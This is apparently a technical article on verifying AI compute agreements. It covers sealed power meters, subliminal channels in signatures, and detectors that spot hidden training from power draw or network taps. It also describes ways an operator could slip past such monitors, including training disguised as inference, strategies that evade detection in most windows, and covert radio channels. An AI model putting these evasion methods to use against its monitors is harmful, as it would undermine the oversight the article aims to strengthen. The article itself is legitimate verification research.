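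The running total helps if the archive is lost but the meter keeps working. Suppose the total is 1,204,300 kWh before a three-hour gap and 1,205,536 kWh afterwards. The row used 1,236 kWh in that time, an average of 412 kW. If the meter had no power, the total can't be used to work out consumption during the gap. A battery makes that less likely, and an agreement could count every unmetered hour as an hour at full load, so that the prover would not benefit from a fault.

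### Data the host can read but not forge

The owner of the building has a different worry, that a sealed box sending messages to a rival might send more than its readings. Simmons studied this problem in plans for a comprehensive test ban, under which one state would have seismic sensors on another's territory. The monitoring state had to know that the host had not forged the data, and the host had to read every message to make sure that the box sent only the agreed information.

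A single secret key cannot both let the host check messages before they leave and prevent it from forging them. Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a host that had the key in advance could forge messages. The host would have to wait for the key until each message had been sent, and trust the monitoring state in the meantime. A key pair removes this wait because the box keeps the private key and the host uses the public key to check each message before forwarding it. A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public keys for treaties with many parties. Every member can then check the data without being able to forge them.

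Simmons found that a signature can carry a hidden message, through what he called a subliminal channel. Some signature methods use a new random number each time, so the same reading has many valid signatures. A rigged box can choose the number to encode a message instead of drawing it at random.

The ElGamal method is an example. Everyone knows a prime number *p* and a base *g*. The box has a private key *u* and publishes *g*ᵘ mod *p*, the remainder after division by *p*. To sign a reading *m*, it picks a number *r*, calculates

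*x* = *g*ʳ mod *p*,

and finds the *y* that satisfies

*m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone who knows *u* can usually solve the second equation for *r*. As a toy example, let *p* = 23, *g* = 5 and *u* = 7. Then (10, 15) and (20, 17) are both valid signatures on the reading 5. An accomplice who knows *u* recovers *r* = 3 from the first and *r* = 5 from the second. In both cases, the host sees a correct signature on the correct reading.

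*The Subliminal Channels in the U.S. Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (Simmons, 1993) points out that the accomplice needs the box's private key and could therefore also forge readings. It shows that DSA, the method the test-ban stations had to use in 2002, permits a similar channel.

The prover can reduce how much data leaks by limiting how often the meter sends a record. With the key size those stations used, each DSA signature uses a 160-bit random number, so at one record a minute the signatures could leak at most about 29 kilobytes a day. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 95,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in two records.

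In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons later proposed a way for all parties to accept the same data. The method links several authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge the data undetected unless all the parties collude. The method assumes that the data acquisition system is sound and addresses only manipulation of the data, so it would not protect against a bypass cable.

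### Cameras under seal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long kept its own instruments in buildings that states control. Its surveillance cameras cover places where nuclear material could leave a plant. Newer cameras sign their images inside a tamper-indicating housing and can run on a battery if mains power fails. Inspectors examine the housing and its seals as well as the images.

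A seal has to be hard to open and close again without leaving evidence, but it does not need to keep anyone out. A simple seal reveals tampering at the next inspection, while an electronic one can report it at once. Sandia's Remotely Monitored Sealing Array, for example, sends a message when somebody breaks its loop of optical fibre. An electronic seal should also send signed messages while it is intact, because an operator who blocked the alarm would then interrupt those messages too.

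Events at Karaj in Iran illustrate the worries on both sides. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop for centrifuge parts where the IAEA had four cameras. Iran removed the cameras. When inspectors saw the remains that September, they found one camera destroyed and its storage medium missing, so the IAEA could not recover those images. Iran said the saboteurs might have used the cameras, but the IAEA's director general dismissed the idea. That December the IAEA agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera before it installed replacements.

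The IAEA shares some equipment with national and regional authorities, including Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Sharing saves money and avoids placing two sets of instruments in a plant, but the IAEA must still be able to reach independent conclusions. To meet the same condition with a shared power meter, inspectors would need direct access to the signed data, a separate way to detect tampering, including by the host, and the right to test the calibration.

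### Who keeps the meter

The choice of custodian determines which party has more to fear from the device.

| Custody | Verifier's main worry | Prover's main worry | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | Forged or low readings | Little beyond the disclosure of agreed readings | Approved design, outside calibration and surprise inspections |
| Verifier | Interference with the cables or power supply | A hidden microphone, radio or data channel | Examination by the prover and strict limits on output |
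| Both | A flaw or tampering that its own checks miss | The same, including a hidden channel | Two sets of seals, with review of outgoing data |

German charging meters come closest to the first arrangement, because the company being checked operates them under public supervision. IAEA cameras are an example of the second. *Novel Authentication* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device for the third, called the "Red Box" and intended for monitoring nuclear warheads. The Red Box checks that data came from authentic monitoring equipment, signs the data and passes them to the host. The host can review the data and remove sensitive parts before forwarding the rest, without reducing the monitor's confidence that what remains is authentic.

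A data centre could use a similar arrangement for its meters. If the meter signed the root of a Merkle tree over its minute-by-minute readings, the prover could withhold one sensitive minute and leave the others verifiable. But the verifier would have to treat a withheld minute as a gap, because the prover could also withhold readings to hide a violation.

The parties could instead put two meters on the same cable, one belonging to each. If one reads 412 kW and the other 330 kW, they know something is wrong without trusting either device. Matching readings would not rule out a bypass around both meters. The prover would also have to accept the verifier's meter in its building, so the meter should do as little as possible. Harack and colleagues envisage narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. A meter with no radio and one slow, readable output would fit that description and be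 easier to inspect than a general-purpose computer. Getting rivals to trust the processor inside the meter is a harder problem.

### Where the instruments would go

The 10,000 accelerators in the running example fill 25 rows. A meter on each row measures the supply close to the chips, but these meters would miss power drawn through a cable that bypasses them, so the verifier also needs a main meter where the grid supply enters the building. Suppose the row meters add up to 10.3 MW, cooling takes 2.2 MW, and transformers and other equipment lose 0.5 MW. The main meter should then read 13.0 MW. If the prover ran 500 more accelerators from a cable that bypassed the row meters, they would use about 0.5 MW, and the main meter would read 4 per cent more than expected.

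An accurate meter could detect that difference, though the prover might try to explain it as extra cooling. A diesel generator inside the building would bypass the main meter, so generators, solar panels and any second grid connection need meters too. Even a complete set of readings would measure only electricity, and what those readings show about the computation is a separate question.

Temperature sensors provide a check on a different principle, because nearly all the electricity that a server uses becomes heat. If water carries the heat away,

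heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise.

If water flows at 10 kilograms a second and has a specific heat of 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, 412 kW warms it by about 9.9 °C. If a tampered meter reported 312 kW, the verifier would expect a rise of only 7.5 °C. The check is fairly coarse, since an error of half a degree in the measured rise changes the power estimate by about 5 per cent, and air may carry away some of the heat.

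Cameras would monitor the equipment but not measure its work. Scher and Thiergart would use them mainly to show whether declared chips leave the building. They could also record anyone who opens a meter cabinet or lays a new cable.

| Instrument | Location | What seals and inspections must prevent | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Grid connection, generators and each row | Moving the current rings, changing the scale factor or opening the case | A source of power that nobody has metered |
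| Temperature and flow sensors | Water pipes entering and leaving each row | Lifting a probe off the pipe, or mixing in water through a side valve | Heat that leaves through the air |
| Camera | Doors, loading bays, meter cabinets and cable routes | Covering the lens, turning the camera or placing a picture in front of it | Activity outside its field of view |

The prover would want the cameras to face away from screens and documents, and might insist on reviewing images before they leave the building. Baker and colleagues also call for extensive vetting and tight limits on any sensors that a verifier installs. They expect that some sensors could be fitted to existing data centres. But they say that someone still has to design and manufacture tamper-proof server enclosures and suitable analogue sensors, though some existing sensors might be suitable.

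## What does electrical power reveal about computation?

Suppose the row meter has passed every inspection and the verifier accepts that 400 accelerators drew 412 kW. The verifier still does not know how much computation the chips did, which matters if an agreement caps the size of training runs. It also does not know whether they were training a model or running one, which matters if the prover has declared only inference. Total energy mainly helps estimate the amount of computation, while moment-to-moment changes in power help identify the kind.

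### What one operation costs

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues model a chip's power as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *P* is the power in watts, *F* is the number of arithmetic operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation uses, and *P*₀ is the power that goes to everything except arithmetic, such as leakage and cooling. If *r* and *P*₀ were fixed, the verifier could solve for *F*. Suppose a chip draws 280 W, of which 80 W is overhead. If each operation costs 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the chip is doing 200 trillion operations a second. If each costs 2 picojoules, it is doing only 100 trillion. The meter reads 280 W in both cases.

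The energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy mainly when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. This energy is roughly proportional to the share of circuits that switch, the amount of circuitry involved, and the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimated how much each factor can matter on NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU.

Number format had the largest effect. Multiplying 32-bit numbers uses much more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit integers (int8), and the most energy-intensive format used 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least. The data also mattered, by a factor of 1.88, because multiplying varied numbers switches many more circuits than multiplying by zero. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that an A100's power could vary by up to 67 per cent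 during the same matrix multiplication, depending only on the values in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that a later group found differences of nearly 40 per cent and repeated some of its experiments on the H100 and two other GPUs.

Where the data sat on the chip changed energy use by only 4 per cent, though the effect would probably be larger for work that spends more time fetching data. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machine, so they estimated the effect of voltage from general knowledge of such chips. Chips raise their voltage at higher clock speeds, and a range of 10 per cent either side of normal would change the energy per operation by a factor of about (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or 1.5.

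An outside power meter does not record the format, the data or the clock speed, so the verifier cannot tell which cost applies.

### A limit on hidden work

The verifier can still set an upper limit on undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues assume the declared work is genuine and ask how much extra work could have run without making the energy total look suspicious. Two things restrict that amount.

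The hidden work needs energy that the verifier cannot account for. Let *r*_hi and *r*_lo be the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use. The verifier has to accept any total up to the maximum for an honest run, in which every operation uses *r*_hi and the overhead is at its highest. If each declared operation used only *r*_lo and the overhead was at its lowest, hidden work could use the rest of that maximum.

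The hidden work also takes time on the machine, so if the declared work occupies 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, the hidden work must fit into the remaining 58 per cent.

To write this down, let *h* be the share of capacity that the declared work occupies, and measure hidden work in units of what the machine could do if it ran the declared format at full speed throughout. Let *r*_cov be the lowest cost of a hidden operation, Δ*P*₀ the width of the range of overhead power, and *F*_max the chip's peak speed in the declared format. The energy limit is

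hidden work ≤ *sh* + *b*,

where *s* = (*r*_hi − *r*_lo) / *r*_cov and *b* = Δ*P*₀ / (*r*_cov × *F*_max). The time limit is

hidden work ≤ *γ*(1 − *h*),

where *γ* is the peak speed of the hidden format divided by that of the declared format.

More declared work makes the energy limit looser and the time limit tighter. The prover decides how much work to declare, so the verifier has to plan for the value of *h* that allows the most hidden work, which is where the two limits are equal. Setting *sh* + *b* = *γ*(1 − *h*) gives *h* = (*γ* − *b*) / (*s* + *γ*), and putting that back into the time limit gives the bound

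*β*\* = *γ*(*s* + *b*) / (*s* + *γ*).

The next table gives the A100 values for a prover that declares work in fp16, a 16-bit format common in AI, and hides work in int8.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules | Measured on fp16 matrix multiplications with different data |
| Lowest cost of a hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules | Measured on int8 multiplications of zeros |
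| Width of the overhead range | 41.2 W | Measured on an idle chip in several states, then widened for meter error |
| Peak speed in fp16 | 312 trillion operations a second | Published by NVIDIA |
| *γ* | 2 | Ratio of NVIDIA's published peaks for int8 and fp16 |

These give *s* = 1.09 / 0.51 = 2.14 and *b* = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 0.26, so

*β*\* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16.

The worst case occurs when *h* is 0.42. The chip then does about 131 trillion declared operations in one second. An honest run could use up to 2.19 picojoules on each, or 287 joules, plus 101 joules of overhead, for a total of 388. A cheating run might need only 144 joules for the same operations and 60 for overhead. That would leave 184 joules, enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each, which is 1.16 times the number of fp16 operations the chip could do in a second. The bound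 can exceed 1 because int8 operations run twice as fast as fp16 operations.

A verifier with only this meter and a check on the declared format therefore could not rule out a hidden workload larger than the machine's declared capacity. But the calculation uses the value most favourable to the cheat in every row of the table, and perhaps no real program could achieve all those values at once. If we use the speeds that the test programs reached instead of NVIDIA's published peaks, the bound falls to 0.91.

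Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs on a second A100 to find out how much of the bound a cheat could use. Both jobs in a pair did the same declared work and used the same total energy, but one also did hidden work. The most they hid this way was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. At that level of declared work, the formula's bound is 0.72. The worst case for this chip is therefore at least 0.41 and, on the measured values, at most 1.16. The upper figure might be too low for a prover that can change the clock speed, since the measurements covered only a narrow range of speeds.

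### Adding to the meter

The bound falls if the verifier can narrow some of these ranges. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the bound for a series of conditions, and each row below also includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | *β*\* | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | Needs a separate check that the declared work ran in that format |
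| The clock speed, and where the data sat on the chip | Not calculated | No method is ready for use |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution | 0.34 | Needs the clock speed, and assumes that the verifier's chips closely match the prover's |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured AI workloads | 0.071 | An assumption about what the prover would hide |
| The chip's overhead never falls to that of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 | An assumption about how the prover runs the chip |

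Of the steps the verifier can take, re-execution brings the largest gain. By running the declared job on its own chips, the verifier learns how much energy the job should use, so it need not allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. Four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, and the bound of 0.34 assumes a mismatch of 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a mismatch of 0.2, which might be more realistic for chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54.

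The verifier gains almost nothing from re-execution if the prover's clock speed is unknown, because the energy used by the same job could then differ by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues mention three possible ways to learn the clock speed, none of which is ready for use. The chip could report it in a signed statement, the data centre could fix it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick it up, since a circuit radiates at the frequency at which it switches.

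The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 rests on a different kind of evidence, a measurement of the energy that useful operations take. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing, so a prover doing useful hidden work would need more energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a real language model on real text in int8 and measured at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the same spare energy would support only a fifth as much hidden work. However, they measured only two versions of one model's layer and do not claim that all useful computation takes this much energy. If hidden work instead uses fp16, as serious training probably would, the original bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

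Even the lowest bound, 0.059, could miss the violation in the running example. If it applied to all 10,000 accelerators, the verifier could not exclude hidden work equal to the full output of 590 of them, and the undeclared training run used only 500, at night. It is unclear whether the bound applies to a whole building, because the prover can choose how to divide its work among the chips. The values also come from an energy counter inside the A100, which the researchers trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the supply cable would include power used for cooling and lost in conversion, so the range of overhead would be wider and the bound higher.

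### The rhythm of training

The calculation uses only the total energy, not when the chip used it. If the energy per operation can vary freely from moment to moment, the timing adds no information about the total amount of work. But it may well show what kind of work the chip was doing.

Large training runs repeat one cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, every chip computes on its share of the data, then the chips combine their results and update the weights. No chip can go on until the slowest has finished, so thousands of chips raise and lower their power together. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to smooth these swings, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95 per cent within a fraction of a second, every few seconds.

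Much of the evidence comes from engineers who worry about the electricity grid. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, describe power swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds. They expect smaller swings from inference, because fewer servers work in step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that an H100 cluster's demand on the grid can change by up to 667 W per GPU between computing and waiting. If all 10,000 accelerators in the running example trained one model, the building's load could rise and fall by up to 6.7 MW, about half of what its main meter normally reads.

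A grid company might notice such a pattern without entering the building. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding training spread over several sites. The method takes one power reading a second from each site's substation and calculates how much of the variation follows a single shared pattern. That share is about a third for three unrelated sites and 1 for three perfectly synchronized sites. The researchers tested the method only on a simulated grid, and they designed it to keep the grid reliable, not to catch anyone hiding training.

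Chaudhary and colleagues describe a brief rise in power when the chips exchange results, whereas Krajacic and colleagues describe a fall. A verifier could use either, because the change only has to repeat.

### Recognising training on a single chip

The clearest measurements come from close to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of training and inference on 17 openly available language models and of 25 other activities, such as sorting, copying data and idling. They then trained a classifier to label each recording as training, inference or other work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models absent from its training data, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing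 the most common category.

Training stood out mainly because, unlike inference, it includes a step that updates the weights. This step spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so the chip draws less current than during the main calculations. Almost all of the useful signal was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

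Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They gave the classifier examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent for the other. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current during a weight update raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the models for which the paper gives figures. At 69 per cent, a 20-day training run would take about 65 days.

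The rates come from a single GPU, and the inference recordings covered only reading prompts, not generating answers. Kimpson later tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new H200 recordings that included both kinds of inference and new attempts to hide training. One classifier caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of those recordings but missed one of the three hidden runs. A verifier could not have known beforehand which result to expect, so the 97 per cent may not hold in another data centre.

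### Comparing current with declared work

Kimpson's own detector learns only from recordings of permitted work, so it does not need examples of every way to disguise forbidden work. He recorded 23.4 hours of current in all. The permitted work was generating answers, reading prompts and idling, all with a small language model of 168 million parameters. He then tested the detector on training, including training disguised in five ways.

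The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings, in which he had hidden 188 episodes of training, the shortest about five seconds long, among declared inference. In every episode, the detector either raised a new alarm or was already sounding one. New alarms typically came after three seconds. The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

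One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but it shows how false alarms could add up across many accelerators. If each of 10,000 accelerators produced one every 8.8 hours, the inspectors would have to deal with about 1,100 an hour. Most of the 8.8 hours was idle time and only about half an hour was declared inference, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six alarms an hour for a single chip.

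An alarm from this detector means that the chip did undeclared work, which may not have been training. The alarm was on almost constantly when the chip ran ordinary non-AI calculations. The detector also flagged a program that performed the steps of training but discarded every update, and so produced no model. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. The agreement would also need a full list of permitted work, because anything missing from the list would set off the detector.

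The recordings of permitted work need the same care. Recordings from one day may not match the next day's work. In a rough test, a detector using a reference made from about four minutes of one day's recording flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. If the recordings leave out a permitted activity, the detector may fail in a way the verifier notices. For example, when the reference contained no idle time, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle.

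Other mistakes produce no alarms. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the detector's examples of permitted work, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms during honest work, as a good detector would. The verifier can expose this fault by running some training openly and checking that the detector responds. The faulty detector responded in only 0.17 per cent of windows. But a detector can pass this test and still miss hidden training, because open training is easy to recognise. The detector whose threshold was contaminated by training missed a hidden run but still flagged more than 99 per cent of open training. The test therefore has to use work that resembles what a cheat would hide, and inspectors should watch the chip while they make the reference recordings.

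### Detecting training from the building's supply

A probe on every GPU would be expensive and intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether a meter on the supply to a whole cluster could detect training from the rhythm of the power draw. They had no measurements from a large data centre, so they simulated the power draw. For training, they followed a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which the computing phase fills 55 to 80 per cent of each iteration. For inference, they built their own model, in which the mix of requests changes at every step, so no single rhythm lasts. They have not compared the inference model with measurements.

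The rhythm of a real run speeds up and slows down, for example when a GPU overheats or a network link is congested. A test for one fixed frequency can miss it, so the detector uses a different method.

1. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It gives each frequency a prominence, which is the logarithm of its strength relative to the typical strength in that frame.
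3. It finds the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest total prominence after a penalty of 1 for each step up or down in frequency.
4. It divides that total by the number of frames. If the result exceeds a threshold, it reports training.

Suppose a rhythm has prominences of 2.0 and 1.8 in the first two frames. In the third, it moves up one step in frequency, where its prominence is 2.1, and the prominence at the old frequency falls to 0.2. The path that follows the rhythm incurs a penalty of 1 for the step and scores (2.0 + 1.8 + 2.1 − 1) / 3 = 1.63. The path that stays at the old frequency scores (2.0 + 1.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 1.33, so the detector follows the rhythm. It would not follow random noise for long, because the penalties would soon outweigh the gains. In the simulations, the threshold was about 0.91.

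At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 per cent of honest five-minute windows, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of windows in which the operator trained openly, even when the rhythm varied widely. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of these windows when the rhythm was steady but only 23 per cent when it varied moderately.

The meter for this can be quite simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second was just as harmful, because each average then covered about one whole iteration and the high and low phases cancelled out. The row meter in the previous section reports one-minute averages, so its records would not show the rhythm. A verifier that wants to look for training has to ask for faster readings when the parties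 agree on the meter.

The prover may resist that request. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure of AI models and even their weights. Those attacks generally relied on signals measured close to the chip. A meter at the building's supply that takes a few readings a second should therefore reveal far less than a probe at one GPU that takes millions.

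The detector may also search too narrow a range of frequencies. Its lowest frequency, 0.3 cycles a second, corresponds to an iteration of about 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a range of 1 to 10 seconds for iterations, and the slowest swings that Krajacic and colleagues describe take 20 seconds. The published detection rates don't cover training with iterations longer than about 3.3 seconds. The verifier could search lower frequencies, but it would need longer frames to resolve them.

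### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator who knows how the detector works and changes the training run to evade it. They tried eight strategies at a total of 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95 per cent of windows at 43 of those settings. The strongest strategy they found evaded it in 73 per cent of five-minute windows.

Training lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier can add up weak evidence. For each window, the researchers calculated *p*, the proportion of honest windows with a score at least as high, and turned it into a factor

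*e* = 1 / (2√*p*).

They multiplied the factors as the day went on and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window that looks suspicious, with *p* = 0.01, multiplies the product by 5, and one that looks completely ordinary, with *p* = 1, halves it. Five such suspicious windows in a row would be enough to raise the alarm, since 5⁵ is 3,125. If the operator is honest, the factor averages 1, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. The guarantee requires the windows to be independent, and they may not be in a real building where some unusual load runs for weeks.

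Over a simulated day, this test caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used one of the two strongest strategies. Running the test for longer would not have caught most of the rest, because the evidence did not build up over time in 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

Hiding also made training less efficient. The researchers trained a language model of 30 million parameters and measured how much extra computation each strategy needed to reach the same accuracy. The strategy that hid best needed 93 per cent more, and the other needed 267 per cent more. With the same chips, a 20-day run would take about 39 or 73 days, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers more time to notice it. Nobody knows whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model, which would be thousands of times bigger, or whether a cleverer strategy could avoid it.

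Equipment installed for legitimate reasons could also weaken the signal. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists smoothing by the GPUs and energy storage in the racks among the ways to protect the grid from training loads, along with limits on how much a data centre's demand may oscillate. Storage that evened out the load completely would remove the rhythm from the main meter's readings. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too.

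Power draw can also fluctuate regularly for innocent reasons. An A100's power management produced a slow oscillation in some tests, and servers that process prompts in large batches may repeat a cycle similar to training's. The verifier could list the known patterns for each building and ignore them, but an operator who knew the list could try to match one.

### Using energy and timing together

The studies differ in where they measure and how much of the evidence is real.

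| Study | Evidence | What it can help to show | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues on total energy | Measurements on A100s, with an assumed effect of clock speed | An upper limit on hidden work | Whether the verifier can learn the clock speed |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Measurements on one H200 | Whether a chip was training | Other chips and other kinds of inference |
| Kimpson | Measurements on one H200 | Whether a chip did something undeclared | False alarms, and the honesty of the reference |
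| Kimpson and colleagues on the building's supply | Simulation, with some costs measured on an A100 | Whether a cluster was running synchronised training | Whether real data centres behave like the model |

If the prover has declared only inference, a steady training rhythm in the power draw contradicts the declaration, and the verifier does not need to know how many operations the chips did. The rhythm is less useful if the agreement allows some training but limits its size, because the detector would also pick up the permitted runs. To judge a run's size, the verifier would have to use total energy, which gives only a loose bound on the number of operations.

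The undeclared run in the running example falls between these cases. It used 500 of the 10,000 accelerators, or 5 per cent. In the simulations, the training run normally made up 90 per cent of the computing load, and the detector still worked at 20 per cent, the lowest share the researchers tried. A main meter might therefore miss the undeclared run. But a row contains only 400 accelerators, so if the prover concentrated the run in a few neighbouring rows, it would make up much of the load on their meters, which could detect it if they took at least two readings a second.

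A test on a real cluster would be more informative than further work with single chips. A single A100 does not have to wait for other chips, and its power varied by only about 0.4 per cent over each iteration, so it cannot reproduce the large power swings of a cluster. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several GPUs with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment.

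## How can network traffic be recorded without being disclosed?

A power meter can show that a row of chips was training, but not which model they trained. The network cables carry that information. An inference job receives its request and returns its answer over a cable, and chips that train a large model together must exchange results at every iteration. Secret work also needs instructions from outside, and its results are of little use until they are sent out. A verifier who could copy everything on the cables could therefore ask the prover to account for all of it.

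Network traffic contains customers' messages and model weights, so no prover would hand over copies of it. Researchers have therefore designed network taps that send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The prover keeps the readable data and must later submit parts of it for examination in its own building, where the verifier's staff cannot read them.

### Which links to copy

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic between machines inside it east-west. Cankaya estimated both in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* for a unit of 256 NVIDIA GPUs of the H100's generation. If the unit served a language model, it would generate about 385,000 tokens a second. A common format adds about 250 bytes of labels to each token, so the unit would send about 0.77 gigabits a second north-south. Its east-west links to other units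 could carry up to 204,800 gigabits a second.

At that rate, the 10,000 accelerators in the running example would send out about 30 gigabits a second, less than a third of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link. This estimate excludes staff logins, file transfers and diagnostics, for which Cankaya had no real figures. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the parts for a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000, or 0.01 per cent of its total price. The table's estimates for each kind of link cover only parts, not the guards and inspections that stop the prover from bypassing a tap.

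| Link | What it carries | What a tap could record | Parts, as a share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre to the outside world | Requests, answers, staff commands, diagnostics | Hashes of everything | About 0.01% |
| Servers to storage | Data sets, model weights, checkpoints | Hashes of everything | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Optical links between servers or groups of servers | Intermediate results of training and inference | Random samples | 0.2 to 1.5% |
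| Copper links inside a rack | Intermediate results among closely connected chips | Nothing until chip or switch makers cooperate | No estimate |

Random samples may be enough on the optical links between groups. The verifier would tap every fibre, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. Cankaya's example records only 0.01 per cent of the traffic. But a single captured block of numbers is practically unique to one computation, and the prover cannot predict which block the recorder will capture. The prover would have to name the training step that produced the block, and the verifier could have that step rerun.

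Copper cables are the main gap in recording traffic with taps. A tap on a copper cable needs electronics in the line, and Cankaya expects at least a year's work before anyone could manufacture one. Manufacturers are also connecting more and more chips by copper. Cankaya thinks NVIDIA's planned NVL576 could train an early-2026 frontier model inside a single rack. Google's pods hold over 9,000 chips, so an entire frontier training run could finish without sending traffic through a tap placed between pods.

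If the agreement only forbids training, the verifier might not need to record anything. Training across many chips needs fast links between them, so the parties could cap the speed of those links instead. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports experiments on AI accelerators in which such caps affected training and inference differently. However, a cap leaves no record of which model ran.

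### The parts of a tap

A passive optical splitter consists of two glass fibres fused together, so that some of the light in one passes into the other. With a 90/10 splitter, nine-tenths of the light continues to its destination and a tenth goes to the tap. The splitter contains no processor, so each party can check it under a microscope. However, the splitter weakens the signal on the live link, and some fast links can tolerate little loss.

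A tap that uses only a splitter is passive, meaning it cannot affect the traffic. An active tap receives each packet and sends out a new one, so it can change the packet's timing and its address labels (headers). This adds a delay that would hardly matter to a customer waiting for an answer but could slow communication between chips. Cankaya therefore recommends active taps at the edge of the data centre and passive ones inside.

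A chip behind the splitter separates the headers from the content (the payload) and hashes the payload. It can do this with fixed circuits and no software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures, would work. Hashing about 410 gigabits a second would use roughly 13 per cent of the circuits on an FPGA that costs about $4,000.

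The designs use a data diode for connections that must carry data in only one direction. The diode can be a fibre with a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. The prover can add splitters to check that nothing travels backwards.

Finally, an enclosure has to block every route that bypasses the taps. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication with the accelerators. In laboratory tests, attackers have used radio emissions from a computer's memory to send about 1,000 bits a second over three metres. Sending a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 250 years, but a short message would take seconds. The verifier would need walls, radio jammers, power-line filters and guards.

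The German stock exchange has used similar equipment, 60 FPGA-based devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic. But the exchange chose its own equipment, whereas rival states would each suspect a tap supplied by the other.

### One request, from capture to challenge

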